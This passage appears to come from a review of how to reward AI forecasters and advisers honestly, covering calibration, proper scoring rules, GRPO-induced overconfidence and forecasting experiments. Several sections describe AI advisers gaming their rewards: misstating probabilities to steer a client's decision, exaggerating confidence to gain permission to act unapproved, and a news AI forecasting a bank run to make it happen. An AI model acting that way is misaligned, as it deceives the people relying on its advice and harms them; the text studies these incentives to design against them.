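If half of all days are wet, a forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry day is badly calibrated but knows exactly which days will be wet. A reward for calibration alone would still give a higher score to a forecaster who always says 50%. Xu and colleagues describe the usual aim as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

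### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can guarantee good calibration without knowing anything about the subject. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved this in 1998 for any sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent chooses to make the forecasts fail.

In a simple version of the method, the forecaster uses only whole percentages from 0% to 100% and keeps a running total for each one. Each time it forecasts a percentage, it adds the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the stated probability to that percentage's total. A positive total means it has rained more often than those forecasts implied. The total for 0% can never be negative, and the total for 100% can never be positive. There must therefore be two neighboring percentages where the lower one has a total of zero or more and the higher one has a total of zero or less.

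Using only its own past record, the forecaster picks one of these two neighbours at random, and it picks a neighbour less often the larger that neighbour's total is. If it rains, the lower value's total tends to get worse and the higher value's total tends to improve by almost the same amount. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. In both cases, the errors largely cancel instead of building up.

The random choice is essential because the weather cannot depend on the random draw. If the forecaster used a fixed rule, it could rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and stay dry otherwise, which would make every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

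Researchers have looked for tests that such a forecaster would fail. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) reports that a charlatan can also pass a broader class of tests similar to calibration. Testing several experts together helps. A method by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart checks the observed frequency separately for each combination of forecasts, such as all the days on which one expert said 30% and another said 60%. An expert who knows the true odds will pass with probability 1, whatever the others do. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* instead compares two experts by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between their total log scores.

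*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces a test of experts with a contract whose payments depend on outcomes, and examines which experts would accept it. Such a contract could keep charlatans out of a market for advice if they chose to turn it down, but an AI model in training has no option to turn down its reward.

A knowledgeable adviser can also pass a calibration test while misleading the company. Suppose half of a company's projects have a 90% chance of success and the other half have 30%, and the company funds anything with a chance of at least 60%. An adviser who wants every project to go ahead can say 60% each time. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because 60% of all the projects succeed, but they lead the company to fund the projects with a 30% chance too. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that a calibration test allows only this kind of distortion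 in the long run. The adviser can merge honest forecasts into their average but cannot spread them further apart. The Brier score penalizes merging, and in this example it rises from 0.15 for honest forecasts to 0.24 for merged ones.

Calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts, and developers can add it afterwards. Foster and Hart replace each forecast with how often the event happened the earlier times the forecaster gave that same forecast. If it rained on only 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. They prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error, whatever the outcomes. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon, 2025) extends such guarantees to many other kinds of outcome, including numbers within fixed limits. Its method recalibrates an existing forecaster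 without reducing its predictive performance, and in tests on energy systems it also improved decisions.

A developer can therefore train the adviser on a proper score and correct its calibration later, but resolution has to come from the adviser's own knowledge. Correcting calibration also requires a steady supply of outcomes, so it works slowly when each result takes years.

### Steering the choice

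Recommendations create a further problem, because the adviser's forecasts influence which forecasts can be checked. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. Earlier forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert believes solar's chance is really 1/3, which would make wind the better investment.

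The company pays the expert for improving the forecast for whichever project it chooses, as measured by a version of the Brier score. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and pays nothing, because the expert agreed with the existing wind forecast. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

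An adviser can also improve its score by steering people toward actions with predictable outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, recast here as a choice between two treatments. The first cures 50% of patients and the second 25%. An honest adviser's expected log score is ln 0.5 = −0.69, because the doctor chooses the first treatment. If the adviser claims that the first treatment cures only 20%, the doctor chooses the second, and the expected score rises to 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56, because the second treatment's outcome is easier to predict.

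Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no score that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when there is only one adviser and the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

The problem does not arise if the action has no effect on what the developer observes, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains. The developer can then work out how good each possible recommendation would have been. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proves that rewarding the value of the recommended action works in such cases, even if the client ignores the advice. The developer must know the value of every action in every situation, which is realistic for umbrellas or small trades but not for surgery or buying a company.

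### Trying every action

The solution of Chen and colleagues is to choose the action at random, with at least some chance for every action, and to divide the score by the probability of the action taken:

reward = proper score of the forecast for the chosen action / probability of choosing that action

If the company chooses wind 10% of the time, it scores the wind forecast only 10% of the time but multiplies the score by ten. On average, the adviser earns the same as if the company had scored every forecast, so the adviser cannot gain by changing which action the company takes.

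The researchers prove that a rule with this property must give every action some chance of being taken. Suppose two experts disagree only about an action the company will never take. Any given report would earn both the same expected score, so no scoring rule could make each expert's own belief the uniquely best report.

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses these scores to train agents. However, someone must commit to occasionally taking an action that looks bad, and Hudson doubts that people would keep that commitment when the action is bad enough.

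The division also makes rewards much noisier. When every forecast was sure to be tested, it took 84 questions to tell a 70% forecast from a 90% one. If the decision maker takes the action the forecast is about only 1% of the time, telling them apart takes about 8,800 decisions, about 88 of which test the forecast.

### Rewarding success as well as accuracy

Developers can avoid random choices by including the quality of the result in the reward. If there are only two outcomes, success (y = 1) and failure (y = 0), it is enough to add one point for success to the negative Brier score:

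reward = y − (p − y)²

An honest adviser who recommends an action with success probability q has an expected reward of q − q(1 − q) = q². This grows with q, so recommending the treatment that cures 50% of patients now gives an expected reward of 0.25, compared with 0.06 for the one that cures 25%. The adviser does best by recommending the better treatment and stating its chance of success correctly.

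The size of the bonus matters. With only half a point for success, the expected reward would be q² − q/2, so a treatment that always fails would earn zero, the same as one that cures half the patients.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study the case with more than two outcomes. They show that a scoring rule gives an adviser the right incentives only if it works like selling the adviser shares in the client's project. In a simple version, the adviser states the project's expected value m and receives m shares at a total price of m²/2. If the project turns out to be worth y, the reward is

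m × y − m²/2

If a project is worth μ on average, the adviser does best by stating m = μ, which earns it an expected μ²/2. A project worth 10 earns the adviser 50 and one worth 8 earns 32, so the adviser recommends the more valuable project.

The number of shares must never be negative. Otherwise the adviser could recommend a project that loses 12 on average, correctly report that average loss, and earn 72 by betting against its client.

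Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that such a rule can reward correct statements about the expected value but not about anything else, such as the risk of a particular complication. Any extra reward for accuracy would lead the adviser to choose a predictable action over a slightly better but less predictable one. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, nevertheless find that adding a suitably scaled proper score to a reward for results can make an adviser's forecasts accurate. In practice, the score has to be small compared with the difference in value between the best action and the next best. When two actions are almost equally good, the score could still affect which one the adviser recommends, but the client would lose little.

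Rewarding the adviser for results also makes its reward depend partly on luck again, and it requires the developer to express the client's goals as a number, which Hudson considers difficult in general.

Hudson therefore proposes using two or more advisers and rewarding each with its own score minus the average of the others' scores, as in Kilgour and Gerchak's competition. Steering the client toward a predictable action improves everyone's score equally, so an adviser gains nothing by it. The client believes the most favourable forecast for each action, and an adviser who exaggerates will lose to an honest rival when the result arrives. The main proof assumes that all advisers know the true odds. In a toy environment, training with this reward made forecasts more accurate and decisions better, and it could eliminate manipulation the models had already learned.

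### Advisers with a stake in the decision

Even a perfectly designed score can fail to keep an adviser honest if the adviser gains something else from the decision. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers AI agents that may act without approval if they report enough confidence. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task and may proceed alone if it reports at least 90%. Reporting 90% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.04, as in the earlier example. If being allowed to proceed adds more than 0.04 to its expected training reward, the agent does better by exaggerating.

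*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that keep self-interested advisers honest. The rules compensate an adviser for what it loses when the client takes an action the adviser likes less. The developer needs to know how large these losses are. They may be easier to determine for an AI model than for a human consultant, because the developer also sets the model's other rewards.

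A client also has to decide which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to install a software update. The company can safely combine "meets target" and "exceeds target" into one outcome, because the distinction would not change its decision. If it combines minor and major failures, it may install an update it should have rejected. An adviser could choose the categories, but the company sees the result of only the action it takes, so it may never learn that the adviser left out something important about the action it didn't take.

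### Forecasts that change the event

Forecasts can also affect the event directly, without anyone choosing from a list of actions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. In the example, a forecast of p makes the true probability of a run

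p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts make themselves true: 10%, 60% and 90%. If the AI says 10%, for example, the chance of a run becomes exactly 10%.

The harmless forecast of 10% and a forecast of 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09. A forecast of 100% does better than either because it raises the chance of a bank run to 94.6%, for an expected score of 0.054. An AI that optimized its Brier score would therefore forecast a 100% chance of a run and probably cause one. Under the log score, it would forecast about 97%, which is closer to the resulting chance of about 94% but almost as bad for the bank.

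Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has this weakness in some situations, even when only one forecast would make itself true. In their simulations with the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. If the forecast's influence is limited, a developer can design a score that makes the error as small as desired for yes-or-no questions, but this is impossible for questions with three or more outcomes.

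Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Boeken and colleagues describe a Covid-19 forecast in which a high predicted chance of many cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them. If the forecast is low, the government does nothing and cases rise. The forecaster can solve this by giving two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Both can be correct as long as the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision. But people then see the outcome only for the option the government chooses, so the forecaster may again gain by influencing that choice.

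The researchers' other remedy is to score an estimate of the forecast's error that does not include irreducible chance. If two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ follow the same forecast, one such estimate is

(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

Its average is (p − q)², without the q(1 − q) term that makes predictable events attractive. Any forecast that makes itself true gets a perfect average of zero, so the AI in the bank example would have no reason to say 100%, but it would still have no reason to prefer 10% over 90%. The estimate also needs two outcomes for each forecast. A hospital can treat two similar patients, but an election has only one result, and some questions never resolve.

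Whether a model learns to influence events depends on how it is trained. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining a model on the outcomes that followed its earlier forecasts leads to self-fulfilling forecasts, if each round treats those outcomes as fixed. Trained this way, the model gets no credit for making events more predictable. Training on past questions also removes the model's influence on the outcomes it is scored on, since a new forecast cannot change an old result. However, Hudson warns that a model trained only on historical data might still use its influence after release, if it has learned to pursue a good score and recognizes that its forecasts now affect events.

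## Experiments in which the true odds are known

Experiments with known odds are the cleanest test of whether a training method produces accurate forecasts or just extreme ones. With real events, researchers need about 84 questions to tell forecasts of 90% from correct forecasts of 70%. When they set the odds, they can see an error of 20 percentage points in a single forecast, because they compare it with the true odds instead of a chance outcome. Luck still affects the training, but they can repeat it with new random outcomes to see how much the result varies.

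### Overconfidence from dividing by the spread

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own probability of yes, chosen at random between 0 and 1, and the answer to each question was drawn at random with that probability. The model was only a table of the probabilities of giving each forecast from 1% to 99% in each category. Its reward was the log score.

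The researchers compared standard GRPO with three alternatives. The first was GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The second was RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward. The third was PPO, which trains a separate model to predict the expected reward and subtracts that prediction instead.

Standard GRPO ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a true rate above 50%, and 1% for every category with a true rate below 50%. The true rates above 50% average about 75%, so events it forecast at 99% happened only about three quarters of the time. The other methods learned the true rates almost exactly.

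| Training method | ECE, 20 categories | ECE, gene data | Accuracy, 20 categories | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

The gene data come from a laboratory experiment that turned down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in human cells. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to give the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of cell activity. They tested it on genes that did not appear in training. Nobody knows the true odds here, so they compared the forecasts with observed frequencies.

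Accuracy in the table is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. It hardly differs between the methods, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. A developer who also tracked the score on held-out questions could have noticed it, because under standard GRPO that score began to fall early in training.

The gene experiment also tested whether a few lucky results turn into a general habit of bold advice. When the researchers left out the division, the forecasts stayed well calibrated even for new genes, so no such habit formed. This was a fairly easy test, though. The researchers designed the question set so that half of the answers were yes, and each answer summarized measurements from many cells, so much of the uncertainty may have come from the model's ignorance rather than irreducible chance.

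### Why the division causes overconfidence

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Half of the model's sampled answers say 70%, and the other half say 90%. As before, the 90% answer's Brier score is better by 0.08 if the event happens and worse by 0.32 if it does not. Each answer's reward therefore differs from the group's average by 0.04 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Expected value |
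|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the rewards | 0.04 | 0.16 | |
| Advantage of the 90% answer, undivided | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of the 90% answer, divided | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

As with the earlier answers of 65% and 95%, the division makes the gain and the loss equal, so training favours the answer that scores higher more often. The division always has this effect when the model samples only two answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then preserves only which answer scored higher.

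Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive what the model learns instead of the true probability. With large groups, training moves the model toward the forecast that would be correct if each outcome had a different probability, proportional to

true probability of the outcome / standard deviation of the rewards if it occurs

In the example, this gives 0.7/0.04 = 17.5 for the event and 0.3/0.16 = 1.9 against it. The model therefore trains as if the event had a 90% chance of happening (17.5/19.4).

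When the sampled answers lie close together, the formula becomes simpler. Writing the odds of a probability p as p/(1 − p), it says that

effective odds = true odds × odds of the model's current answer

This holds for the Brier score, the log score and every other smooth proper score. A small change in a forecast of p must affect the reward p/(1 − p) times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Otherwise, a forecaster who believed the probability was p could expect a higher reward by reporting a slightly different one.

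The formula shows why the forecasts in the 20 categories moved to the extremes. If the model has already learned the correct answer of 70%, both odds are 7/3 and the effective odds are 49/9, or a probability of 84%. Once the forecasts have moved to 84%, the effective probability is 93%, and the forecasts keep rising to the highest one available. For events with a chance below 50%, the forecasts fall to the lowest one. In a simulation, Bereket and Leskovec found no bias when the answers were spread evenly from 1% to 99%, so the bias may appear only after the model has started to learn.

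With more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger language model, on real events. As in the gene experiment, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top-ranked outcome was correct.

Leaving out the division can cause problems when the reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, standard GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time on average, while GRPO without the division never did. Dividing each reward by its own spread raised the figure to 81%, but dividing a Brier score this way would bring back the overconfidence. The problem is avoidable, since Ye and colleagues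 improved the model's forecasts by combining an undivided Brier score with a penalty for incorrect format.

### Arithmetic with coin-flip answers

Levy's (2025) Oxford master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much worse a model performs when it learns from random outcomes instead of the probabilities behind them. Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. For example, the program replaced an answer of 40 with 100 with a probability of 40%, and with 0 otherwise. A model trained on these labels got a reward based on the squared difference between its answer and the label.

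Levy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in this way. For comparison, Levy trained a second copy on the true answers and rewarded a third only for writing its answer in the correct format. The score was how often each copy gave exactly the original answer.

| Training signal | Share of exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| True answer | about 0.75 |
| Correct format only | about 0.675 |
| Random outcome, 0 or 100 | about 0.65 |

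The result for random outcomes is an average over several runs of 512 examples, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Performance depended heavily on which outcomes happened to be drawn. In one of Levy's first two runs, the model trained on random outcomes did almost as well as the one trained on true answers, and in the other it performed close to the model rewarded only for format.

Levy concluded that training on random outcomes was actively harmful in most cases, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it is worse than training on true probabilities. The model trained on random outcomes scored four standard deviations below the model trained on true probabilities, but only one below the model rewarded for format. Exact matches are also a strict measure, because an answer of 42 counts as wrong when the correct answer is 40, although it would be an excellent forecast. Under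 the Brier score, it takes about 1,500 outcomes to tell a forecast of 45% from a correct one of 40%, so 512 examples could hardly have taught the model such fine distinctions.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy acknowledged another weakness. The experiments divided by the standard deviation, which Levy now believes weakens the thesis's results for outcome-based training. With random outcomes, the division pushes an answer of 40 toward 0 and an answer of 60 toward 100. It doesn't introduce this bias when the reward uses the true answer, because the correct answer then always scores best. The model trained on random outcomes was therefore hampered by both noise and bias, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Levy nevertheless went on to use prediction-market prices instead of outcomes when training on real events.

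### Football and averaged outcomes

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast who would win American football games in progress. Thousands of past games and a betting market give good estimates of the true odds, though the exact odds are not known.

Training on the result of each game failed, and the researchers give two reasons. A single result is a noisy target, so the reward pulled the model toward whatever happened to occur. The training also degraded the reasoning the model wrote before each forecast into incoherent arguments.

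Football poses an additional difficulty because every play of a game shares the same result, so a hundred forecasts from one game contain much less information than a hundred from different games. In *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024) simulated a simplified version of football in which the true chances of winning were known, and found these chances hard to recover from such noisy, correlated results.

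Singh and colleagues reduced the noise by replacing the game's result with the share of past games that teams won from a similar situation. If teams in that situation won 260 of 400 past games, the target is 65%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. A single result, coded as 0% or 100%, would differ from 65% by at least 35 points.

GRPO normally makes every word of a successful answer more likely, including bad arguments that preceded a lucky forecast. The experiments included two methods meant to protect the reasoning from this. In one, the model gives its forecast without any reasoning. In the other, it still writes its reasoning, but the program applies the update only to the part of the answer that states the probability.

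When it forecast directly, the trained model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model without this training. But its Brier score was no better than that of the general-purpose model or a simple table of past win rates. The market had a slightly better score than all three, which the researchers attribute to live information from the game. There is no sign that the training taught the model anything that was not already in the table.

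Training on averaged targets can discourage good judgement. Suppose teams in a given situation win 65% of the time, but one team's quarterback is injured, so its true chance is 50%. A forecast of 65% gets the highest reward, so a model that correctly accounts for the injury gets a lower reward than one that ignores it. Training on the game's result would favour the 50% forecast, but only on average over many such games.

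Training on single outcomes can work, as the gene experiment shows. Qwen3-4B also wrote out its reasoning there, and its forecasts became well calibrated without any protection for the reasoning. The difference may be due to the strong correlation among football results. Bereket and Leskovec warn, though, that their model's calibrated forecasts do not necessarily reflect careful reasoning about uncertainty.

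### Does the reasoning need a reward?

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) let a model write its reasoning, then read off the probability it gave to each possible answer. They used the Brier score to train only these probabilities and did not reward the reasoning. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, four small models trained this way had Brier scores 0.07 to 0.08 lower (on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better) than the same models trained with GRPO to pick the right answer. The models trained with GRPO also had a confidence of at least 99% in more than 60% of their wrong answers, compared with about 1% or less for those trained with the Brier score.

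The researchers then added a stage that rewarded the reasoning according to the Brier score of the forecast that followed, but they detected no improvement. A proper reward for the reasoning also did no better than simply rewarding it when an answer sampled afterward was correct.

These results fit the football study, in which shielding the reasoning from the reward did no harm. But the extra stage used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, short reasoning, and questions with fixed answers, so luck played no part in whether an answer was right. Gao and colleagues say the stage does not prove that rewards for reasoning are unnecessary.

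The odds were known in another of their tests, which used 1,599 language questions that 100 people had each answered, often differently. Each time a question came up in training, the program used one randomly chosen person's answer, and the researchers later compared the model's probabilities with all 100 answers. Scoring the forecast after each piece of reasoning separately worked better than scoring the average of several forecasts. If the correct probability is 60%, forecasts of 30% and 90% average out correctly, but a client who asks once gets only one of them.

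### Asking which prediction came closer

A developer could show a judge two predictions and ask which was closer to what happened, instead of scoring probabilities. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, using a simulated robot that pushes a cube past an object it must not touch. They calculated the exact chance of each of 12 possible outcomes by running all 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error.

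The starting model's estimates of the danger were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. It was then trained with a standard method for learning from comparisons, which raises the probability of the winning prediction relative to the losing one. After this training, the model gave 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that did not occur in any of the 80 runs. Models trained on the actual outcomes gave such events at most 1.4 points.

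The method can assign probability to an impossible outcome. Suppose a plan either fails badly or succeeds completely, each with a 50% chance, and never ends in between. A prediction of a middling result is closer than a prediction of success when the plan fails, and closer than a prediction of failure when it succeeds. Each of the three predictions wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so the method gives each a probability of one third. More comparisons do not correct this, because equal probabilities fit them best.

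In the robot task, the distortion made the model overestimate the danger and reject safe pushes. This lowered the score by about 3 points per decision, where a successful push is worth 100. Choosing a new danger threshold removed the loss, but this requires the true odds, which a developer who relies on comparisons probably does not have. Excluding physically impossible outcomes also reduced the loss to below 1 point.

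### Copying lucky decisions

Some methods train a model to imitate past decisions that turned out well. From records of earlier runs, each labelled with its total reward, the model learns which actions went with which rewards. When the user then asks for a high reward, the model takes the actions that led to one in the records.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed why this fails when chance affects the results. Suppose half of the records contain a safe action that always earns 1, and half contain a gamble that earns 5 or loses 5 with equal probability. Every record with a reward of 5 contains the gamble, so a model set to obtain 5 will gamble every time and earn 0 on average. Adding more records would not change this. In the theoretical examples where training counted both gains and losses, more data did eventually reveal that the gamble was a poor choice.

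Their fix groups the recorded runs by what the player did, regardless of how the chance events turned out, and replaces each run's reward with its group's average. Every gamble is then labeled 0 and every safe action 1, so a model given the highest available label as its target chooses the safe action. The fix worked in a simple gambling game, in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent and in the puzzle game 2048. It depends on having enough similar decisions to average over.

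*CoupVisor* (2026) trained advisers for a bluffing card game from records of play. One of its rewards gives a point for copying a recorded move only if the player who made it went on to win, so a reckless bluff counts as good play if it happened to work. The main finding was that the definition of the reward, not the learning algorithm, determined which of the trained players won.

### Removing luck from the score

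Poker players have long known that the better player can lose for weeks. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) developed a method, *AIVAT*, that removes much of the luck from a poker result. For each chance event, such as the deal of a card, it compares the estimated value of the player's position after the event with the average over all the cards that could have come:

adjusted result = actual result − sum over chance events (value after the event − average value over all possible events)

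Suppose two players have each bet 100 and one of them has an 80% chance of winning when the last card comes. That player's expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. If the player wins, the card was worth 40 more than expected, so the adjusted result is 100 − 40 = 60. If the player loses, the card was worth 160 less than expected, so the adjusted result is −100 + 160 = 60, and the player gets the same credit for the decision as after a win.

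The corrections average zero, so poor estimates of the values leave more luck in the result but do not favour either player. The method also adjusts for random choices by a player whose strategy is known. In a match between a poker program and human professionals, it cut the standard deviation by 85%, so the same conclusion required about 1/44 as many hands.

*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea during training. The model played Twenty Questions, and its reward was the amount of information each question produced. If there are 200 equally likely animals and half are mammals, asking whether the animal is a mammal always produces 1 bit. Asking whether it is a horse produces 7.6 bits if the answer is yes and almost nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.05 bits. A reward based on the realized answer therefore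 sometimes favours the horse question by a wide margin.

The researchers compared this reward with the expected information, averaged over all 200 animals and every possible answer. The model trained on the expected reward asked more informative questions and solved more games about animals, plants and countries, but not about celebrities. Removing luck may not explain all of the improvement, because the expected reward covered all 200 animals, while the training games used only 100 of them.

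### How far the results carry over to strategy

Experiments with known odds can more easily show that a training method is unsuitable for strategic advice than that it is suitable. The bias from dividing by the spread, for example, follows from the arithmetic of the reward, so it will distort forecasts about mergers as it did forecasts about 20 artificial categories. But a method that works with artificial odds may still fail on mergers because there is too little data.

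Each of the 20 categories contained about 500 questions, enough to estimate its rate to within about 2 percentage points. With ten comparable mergers, the typical error would be up to 16 points, and people would disagree about which mergers are comparable. The odds in the experiment also stayed fixed, whereas a merger's odds change with interest rates and competition law. Levy's arithmetic problems are closer to strategic decisions in that each has its own probability and only one outcome. But one skill solves all the arithmetic problems, and strategic decisions may not have as much in common.

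Developers could create more data by simulating companies or wars, but a model may learn only the situations that the simulator covers. Shi and colleagues' robot model was accurate when the obstacle was in new positions. When they varied the distance to the edge of the table instead, its average error rose to 29 points, barely better than the 31 points from always giving the same forecast. Kriz and colleagues trained one version of their model only on mammals and then had it play with all animals. On non-mammals, it did worse than the model had before training. Similarly, a simulated economy without banking crises could train an adviser to ignore them.

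There is some evidence of broader transfer. Kriz and colleagues also trained a model on a version of Twenty Questions about diseases and tested it on simulated conversations with patients. In 92 cases from medical specialties outside the training, a separate model using the trained model's questions reached the correct answer 90.2% of the time, up from 84.8% before training. That is a gain of five cases, and each figure has a standard error of more than 3 percentage points. The test measured information gathering, a skill a strategist also needs, but the patients' answers came within seconds and did not depend on anyone's decisions.

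The methods for removing luck only partly carry over to decisions whose true odds are unknown. Nobody can calculate the probability of a new technology or a change of government the way a poker program can calculate the odds of drawing a card. But markets put a price on some chance events. If an airline's expansion succeeds because fuel becomes unexpectedly cheap, an evaluator can compare the fuel price with the futures price on the day of the decision and subtract the windfall. This adjustment is fair if the futures price was a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't remove luck from events that markets don't price.

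## Training runs on real events

The true odds of real events are unknown, so researchers have to score a trained adviser on the outcomes of later questions. Even so, most training runs since 2025 have made models better forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within days or weeks.

### Ten thousand Polymarket questions

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date before the market's scheduled close and showed the model headlines from before that date. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repetition taught it the answers. In a second set of experiments, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from news articles and similar sources. They tested on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

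| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1, then a leading model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |

ReMax is an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward and, like the modified GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The lead over o1 is less certain, because the best score combines seven forecasts for each question, which usually improves the score by itself, and the modified GRPO's lead of 0.010 was not statistically significant.

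The division in standard GRPO causes overconfidence. With it, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Extreme forecasts are sometimes correct, so these shares alone do not prove overconfidence, but many of standard GRPO's forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. In one case the model wrote that it was "improbable" that President Trump would say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press event, but gave a probability of zero.

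Without the division, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. The researchers added penalties for both problems and for missing explanations, and a possible bonus for good explanations, so the reward no longer depended only on outcomes. With these additions and the larger set of questions, 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges.

### Questions generated from the news

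Prediction markets list a limited number of questions, so several groups have used language models to write more. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions. A second language model looked up the outcomes in later news. The reward was the log score, and the researchers kept forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% so that no penalty could be infinite.

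On 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, training lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Qwen3-235B, which is seven times as large but did not have this training, scored 0.211. The starting score was hardly better than the 0.25 that a model would get by always saying 50%. The ECE also fell, from 0.218 to 0.104. If the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies were about equally large in every group of forecasts, the calibration part of the Brier score fell from 0.047 to 0.011, which would be about half of the total improvement. A developer could have achieved much of this calibration gain by correcting the original model's forecasts afterwards.

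Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, wanted questions that a model could not get right half the time by guessing. For a question such as "Who will become prime minister of Ukraine?", the model gives a name and the probability that the name is correct. A program generated about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,000 news articles, and the researchers kept 52,183. They trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters, on these and 2,000 yes-or-no questions.

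The first reward considered was y − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gives for its answer. This formula rewards an adviser for both success and accuracy. If the model honestly reports its probability q of being right, its average reward is q². For a hard question where the best guess has a 5% chance, that is only 0.0025, compared with 0 for answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero. The reward therefore gave the model almost no incentive to look for a good guess, and it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

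The researchers fixed this by adding an extra point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the 5% guess to 0.0525. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Reporting an honest probability is still optimal, because the extra point does not depend on the stated probability. Rewarding correctness alone made calibration so poor that the model scored worse than if it had always given a probability of zero.

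On 302 questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 15 times as many parameters. Training also improved calibration on tests of general knowledge and science, so some of what the model learned about stating its confidence applied beyond the news.

The forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B itself, as it describes in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026). It used about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would happen by a given date, and the Brier score as the reward. Training was steadier with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score limits the penalty for any one mistake. Mantic tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament, using the site's version of the log score:

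baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened)

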